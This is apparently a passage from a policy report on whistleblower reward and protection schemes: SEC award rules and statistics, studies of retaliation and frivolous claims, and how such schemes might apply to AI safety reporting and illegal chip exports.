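People report more when losing their job would hurt them less. Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, compared workplace safety complaints across American states as unemployment benefits changed, and found that more generous benefits led to more complaints. The result is more convincing because the benefits weren't designed for whistleblowers, so lawmakers were unlikely to have raised them in response to a rise in safety problems. This is one of the more useful findings for AI because the complaints concerned physical danger rather than fraud.

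Unemployment benefits would hardly matter to an engineer earning $500,000 a year. Equivalent protection for that engineer would be fast replacement of lost income or a quick court order to keep the job.

Internal reporting also seems to help companies. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, used records from a company that runs hotlines for more than 1,000 American businesses. They found that a one-standard-deviation increase in reports was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less in settlements over three years. The hotlines may not be the cause, since well-run companies may have both busier hotlines and fewer lawsuits. Still, a company with very few internal reports shouldn't assume it has very few problems.

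There is less evidence on the EU's Whistleblower Directive. A 2017 study for the European Commission forecast that better protection could bring benefits of €5.8 billion to €9.6 billion a year in public procurement alone. The Directive required the Commission to report on the effects of national laws by 17 December 2025, but no completed evaluation appears to be public. The Commission's 2024 review of the Directive examined whether countries had written the rules it requires into law, not whether more people report or fewer lose their jobs for doing so.

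The Directive will be hard to evaluate well. Member states have to send the Commission figures on reports and investigations only if they hold them centrally, and many lack comparable figures from before the Directive. A rise in reports could mean more wrongdoing, more trust in the channel or better record-keeping.

### How a reward is calculated

The SEC's scheme is the usual model for proposals to pay whistleblowers. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) sets out the main conditions. A person must voluntarily provide original information that leads to a successful enforcement action with more than $1 million in monetary sanctions. The award is between 10% and 30% of the money collected.

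| Sanctions ordered | Amount collected | Total award |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| $10 million | $10 million | $1 million to $3 million |
| $50 million | $50 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| $50 million | Nothing | Nothing |

The situation in the last row does occur. In 2025 the SEC recognised a whistleblower who had explained complicated transactions and identified key witnesses, but it paid nothing because it had not collected any money.

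In the $10 million case, the whistleblower would normally get the full 30%. The SEC presumes the maximum award if it expects that award to be no more than $5 million and nothing counts against the claimant, such as an unreasonable delay in reporting. For larger awards, it considers how significant the information was and how much the person helped. Several whistleblowers share one award, so ten people who reported the same $10 million fraud would share at most $3 million.

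A whistleblower who took part in the misconduct may get a smaller award. In the 2025 fiscal year, the SEC reduced four awards for that reason and eight for late reporting. The SEC pays awards from a fund financed by sanctions on lawbreakers, so they don't reduce what harmed investors get back.

### What the SEC has paid

The SEC's latest figures are for the year to September 2026.

| Fiscal year | Awards to individuals | Total | Average |
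|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | 48 | $60 million | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million |

The 2026 figures come from *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026), and the 2024 total comes from *A Year of Change, A Year in Review* (Outten & Golden, 2026). Law firms that represent whistleblowers published both. The commodities regulator, which runs a similar programme, also awarded just over $158 million, but in only 15 awards (Fuson, 2026, *CFTC Grants 15 Whistleblower Awards Totaling Over $158 Million*).

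Average awards are misleading because a few people get most of the money. *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026) reported in August that three people had received nearly 90% of the $88 million awarded so far that year, while 14 had received less than $500,000 each.

Most people who send a tip receive no award. The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in 2025, about 12,000 of them from two people. Excluding those two people's tips, the SEC received more than 300 tips for each person who received an award. This ratio is only a rough guide, because awards are usually for tips sent years earlier and many people never apply for one.

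Future awards may also be smaller. Whistleblowers receive a share of what companies pay, so even someone who gives an excellent tip earns less if the regulator accepts a smaller settlement. The SEC obtained orders for $1.095 billion in the 2026 fiscal year (SEC (2026)), down from about $2.7 billion, excluding some unusual cases, the year before (Orrick (2026)).

### Do rewards attract weak claims?

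Rewards worth millions could tempt people to report guesses. British financial regulators opposed rewards in 2014 partly because they had found no evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of reports.

The evidence has improved since then. In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied court rulings that made it more or less attractive to sue under the False Claims Act in different parts of the United States. Stronger incentives produced more lawsuits. The government also investigated them for longer, and joined and settled larger shares of them. If the extra suits had mostly been worthless, those shares should have fallen.

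Dyck and colleagues also found no sign that frivolous suits were more common in healthcare, where the rewards are stronger. Together, these results answer the objection well, at least for fraud against the government. But people suing under the False Claims Act usually need a lawyer who will work for a share of the winnings and so has good reason to turn down a weak case, while complaints sent through a web form don't go through that screening.

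Two people sent the SEC 12,000 tips, which shows how many reports a few people can generate, although officials can at least group tips from the same sender. The SEC can permanently bar people who make three or more frivolous award claims, and it barred five in 2025. A laboratory experiment by Mechtenberg and colleagues also gives reason to worry about unfounded reports, but it tested protection from dismissal, which helps a reporter even if nobody pays a fine. A liar gains much less from a reward that depends on a successful case.

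### Do they discourage internal reporting?

Companies worry that employees will take a problem straight to the government before managers can fix it. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) raises this concern about a US Justice Department pilot programme that pays for reports of certain corporate crimes. The law firm also points out that a company gets credit for reporting itself only if the department doesn't already know about the problem. The company and the whistleblower may therefore race to report first, which is mostly good for officials.

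In several earlier annual reports, the SEC said that around 80% of the employees who won awards had first raised the matter internally, so the available figures don't suggest that employees usually bypass their employer. The programme encourages internal reporting, which can increase an award. In 2025 the SEC reduced no awards for interference with an internal reporting system.

But these figures cover only people who won awards, and leave out anyone who would have told a manager if there had been no reward. So the evidence against this objection is weaker than the evidence against the first. The objection also matters more for AI than for fraud, because the developer can usually fix a dangerous model faster than any regulator. A sensible scheme would let an engineer report internally and keep their priority for a reward over someone who went to the regulator a day later.

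Rewards could also discourage people who would have reported out of conscience. In *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel gave about 2,000 employees hypothetical cases of misconduct and found that offering a reward could make reporting less likely, particularly when the misconduct already seemed morally serious. People may act differently in real cases, but AI safety staff seem like the kind of people this might apply to.

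### Why percentage rewards fit AI safety badly

When a reward is a percentage of a fine, reports of most AI safety problems earn nothing because there is no fine. If an engineer warns that a lawful model could help someone make a weapon, and the company fixes it, the engineer gets no reward even though the report worked.

Even where the developer has broken the law, the fine may be too small for the whistleblower to earn an award. If California copied the SEC's rule that sanctions must exceed $1 million, a report about a single violation of SB 53 could never qualify, because $1 million is the maximum penalty. The EU's fines are large enough, but its Whistleblower Directive doesn't provide for rewards. A developer with €5 billion in yearly turnover could be fined up to €150 million for breaching its main duties, and an award of 10% to 30% of that would be €15 million to €45 million.

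Equity makes the problem worse. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that most OpenAI staff could lose lucrative future payouts and that they work at will, so the company can generally dismiss them without giving a reason.

Suppose an engineer would lose $2 million in unvested shares if dismissed, and thinks reporting carries a 25% risk of dismissal. The expected loss is $500,000. If the report has a 5% chance of leading to a fine that the regulator collects, the engineer would need a $10 million award to break even. At the maximum award of 30% of the fine, that requires a fine of about $33 million, or more than 33 violations of SB 53 at the highest penalty. This calculation leaves out lost salary, legal fees and the possibility of winning a retaliation case, and many people don't decide this way.

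Shares the engineer already owns are another reason to stay silent. If someone holds $5 million in shares and a report reduces the company's value by 5%, they lose $250,000 even if nobody finds out who sent it. Laws against retaliation can't prevent that loss. Rewards might therefore work better for contractors, who often have no shares, and for former employees who have sold theirs.

Car safety shows that large rewards can work outside finance. In 2021 the US road safety regulator awarded more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer who had reported problems with engine defects and recalls. US car safety law also offers whistleblowers 10% to 30% of penalties above $1 million. The regulator could reward Kim because carmakers have a legal duty to recall defective vehicles promptly, and Hyundai and its affiliate Kia had agreed to pay penalties. A comparable AI law would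 need an equally clear duty to fix a dangerous model.

Another option is a fixed payment for a report that officials verify, whether or not it leads to a fine. A regulator might pay $500,000, funded by a levy on large developers, for a report that reveals a serious safety failure the developer must then correct. This would cover some dangers that break no law, but officials would have to decide what counts as serious, and disappointed reporters would dispute their decisions. The payment would still not outweigh the engineer's shares. Helping with lost income seems a better first step, given what Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found.

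### Rewards for reporting illegal chip exports

Percentage rewards suit chip smuggling much better. Exporting certain advanced AI chips from the United States without a licence is illegal, the chips are physical goods with invoices and serial numbers, and the fines can be large. The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would give 10% to 30% of the fine the government collects to people whose original information led to it. Its award clause has no $1 million minimum, unlike the SEC's scheme, so a collected fine of $800,000 would bring $80,000 to $240,000 in awards.

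The Commerce Department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and would have to open a formal investigation if it was. It would update the reporter within 90 days and at least every 90 days after that, though it could leave out anything that might compromise the investigation. American courts are more willing to enforce specific duties like these, which are stronger than anything SB 53 gives a member of the public.

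The bill also addresses some of the objections to rewards. People would have to submit their information under penalty of perjury to receive an award, and the department could ban those who repeatedly sent reports that weren't credible. Compliance staff and certain auditors would normally get nothing for information learned through their work, but could become eligible 120 days after raising it internally. They would not have to wait if, for example, they reasonably believed the company was obstructing an investigation. A 120-day wait may be tolerable for reports about chips, but it would be far too long for a report about a model due for release the following week.

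An insider might be able to report a violation earlier than an outside investigator. Lawfare recounts that TechInsights, an independent research firm, discovered that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC appeared to have made a chip for Huawei, a Chinese company under US export restrictions. TSMC then reported the violation to the US authorities, but millions of chips had already gone to China. TechInsights could examine a finished chip, but someone at a company that placed the orders might have known where the chips were going before TSMC made them.

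Insiders can also supply proof of what a company knew. According to Lawfare, criminal penalties for exporters require a wilful violation, and officials are reportedly reluctant to impose even civil penalties without evidence of knowledge. An email between a salesperson and a smuggler could provide conclusive evidence of that knowledge.

The bill covers people who aren't US citizens, and reporters could stay anonymous at first, for example by reporting through a lawyer. A bookkeeper at a small trading company in Singapore probably has no valuable shares to lose, and a $1 million award might be worth decades of pay. The bill's protection against retaliation would be less useful to the bookkeeper because it relies on American courts.

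IAPS, a think tank that favours the bill, argues in its *Issue Brief* that the programme would probably pay for itself, and says that the SEC's programme has helped to generate over $6 billion in penalties. The argument is plausible, but some of the SEC's cases would have succeeded without a tip, and fines on smugglers may be harder to collect than fines on banks.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act has got further than most AI bills. The House version cleared committee on 22 April 2026 (Congress Docket's *H.R. 6322 Stop Stealing our Chips Act*), and the Senate passed its version on 20 May (Congress Docket's *S. 1473 Stop Stealing our Chips Act*). In June the proposal was still pending in the House, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). It does not appear to have become law since, and it will lapse in early January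 2027 unless Congress passes it before then.

### How far the evidence carries over to AI

The findings about access and retaliation probably carry over best to AI. Employees in AI, as in accounting, know things that auditors and regulators don't. There is no obvious reason why AI engineers would be more willing than nurses or accountants to risk their jobs, since they have, if anything, more to lose.

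The findings on deterrence depend more on the rules being clear. A finance director knows that inventing revenue is illegal, and may stop if a colleague could earn a reward by reporting it. A developer that has broken no law and believes its model is safe enough has less to fear from a report.

It is also much harder to tell whether an AI report was right. Dey and colleagues could judge quality by whether the government joined a lawsuit and whether the defendant paid. But if an engineer reports a 2% chance that a model will cause a disaster, and the company delays the release and fixes the flaw, there was a 98% chance of no disaster anyway. Fifty such reports, all accurate, would concern only one expected disaster in total, so counting disasters would take far too long to show whether reporting works.

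Regulators could measure earlier steps, such as how often a reported test result proved genuine, how often the developer had already fixed the problem, and how often a safeguard changed because of the report. They could publish these figures without naming anyone, although with only a few large developers they would need to group the figures carefully.

Aviation is a closer comparison for danger that is uncertain and often lawful. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots, air traffic controllers and others report near misses and hazards. It removes names before sharing what it learns, and receives roughly 100,000 reports in a typical year. Reporters get no money, but the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report within ten days. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but better aircraft, training and navigation also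 contributed, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the reports. AI developers have far fewer employees than the aviation industry, which would make anonymity harder to preserve.
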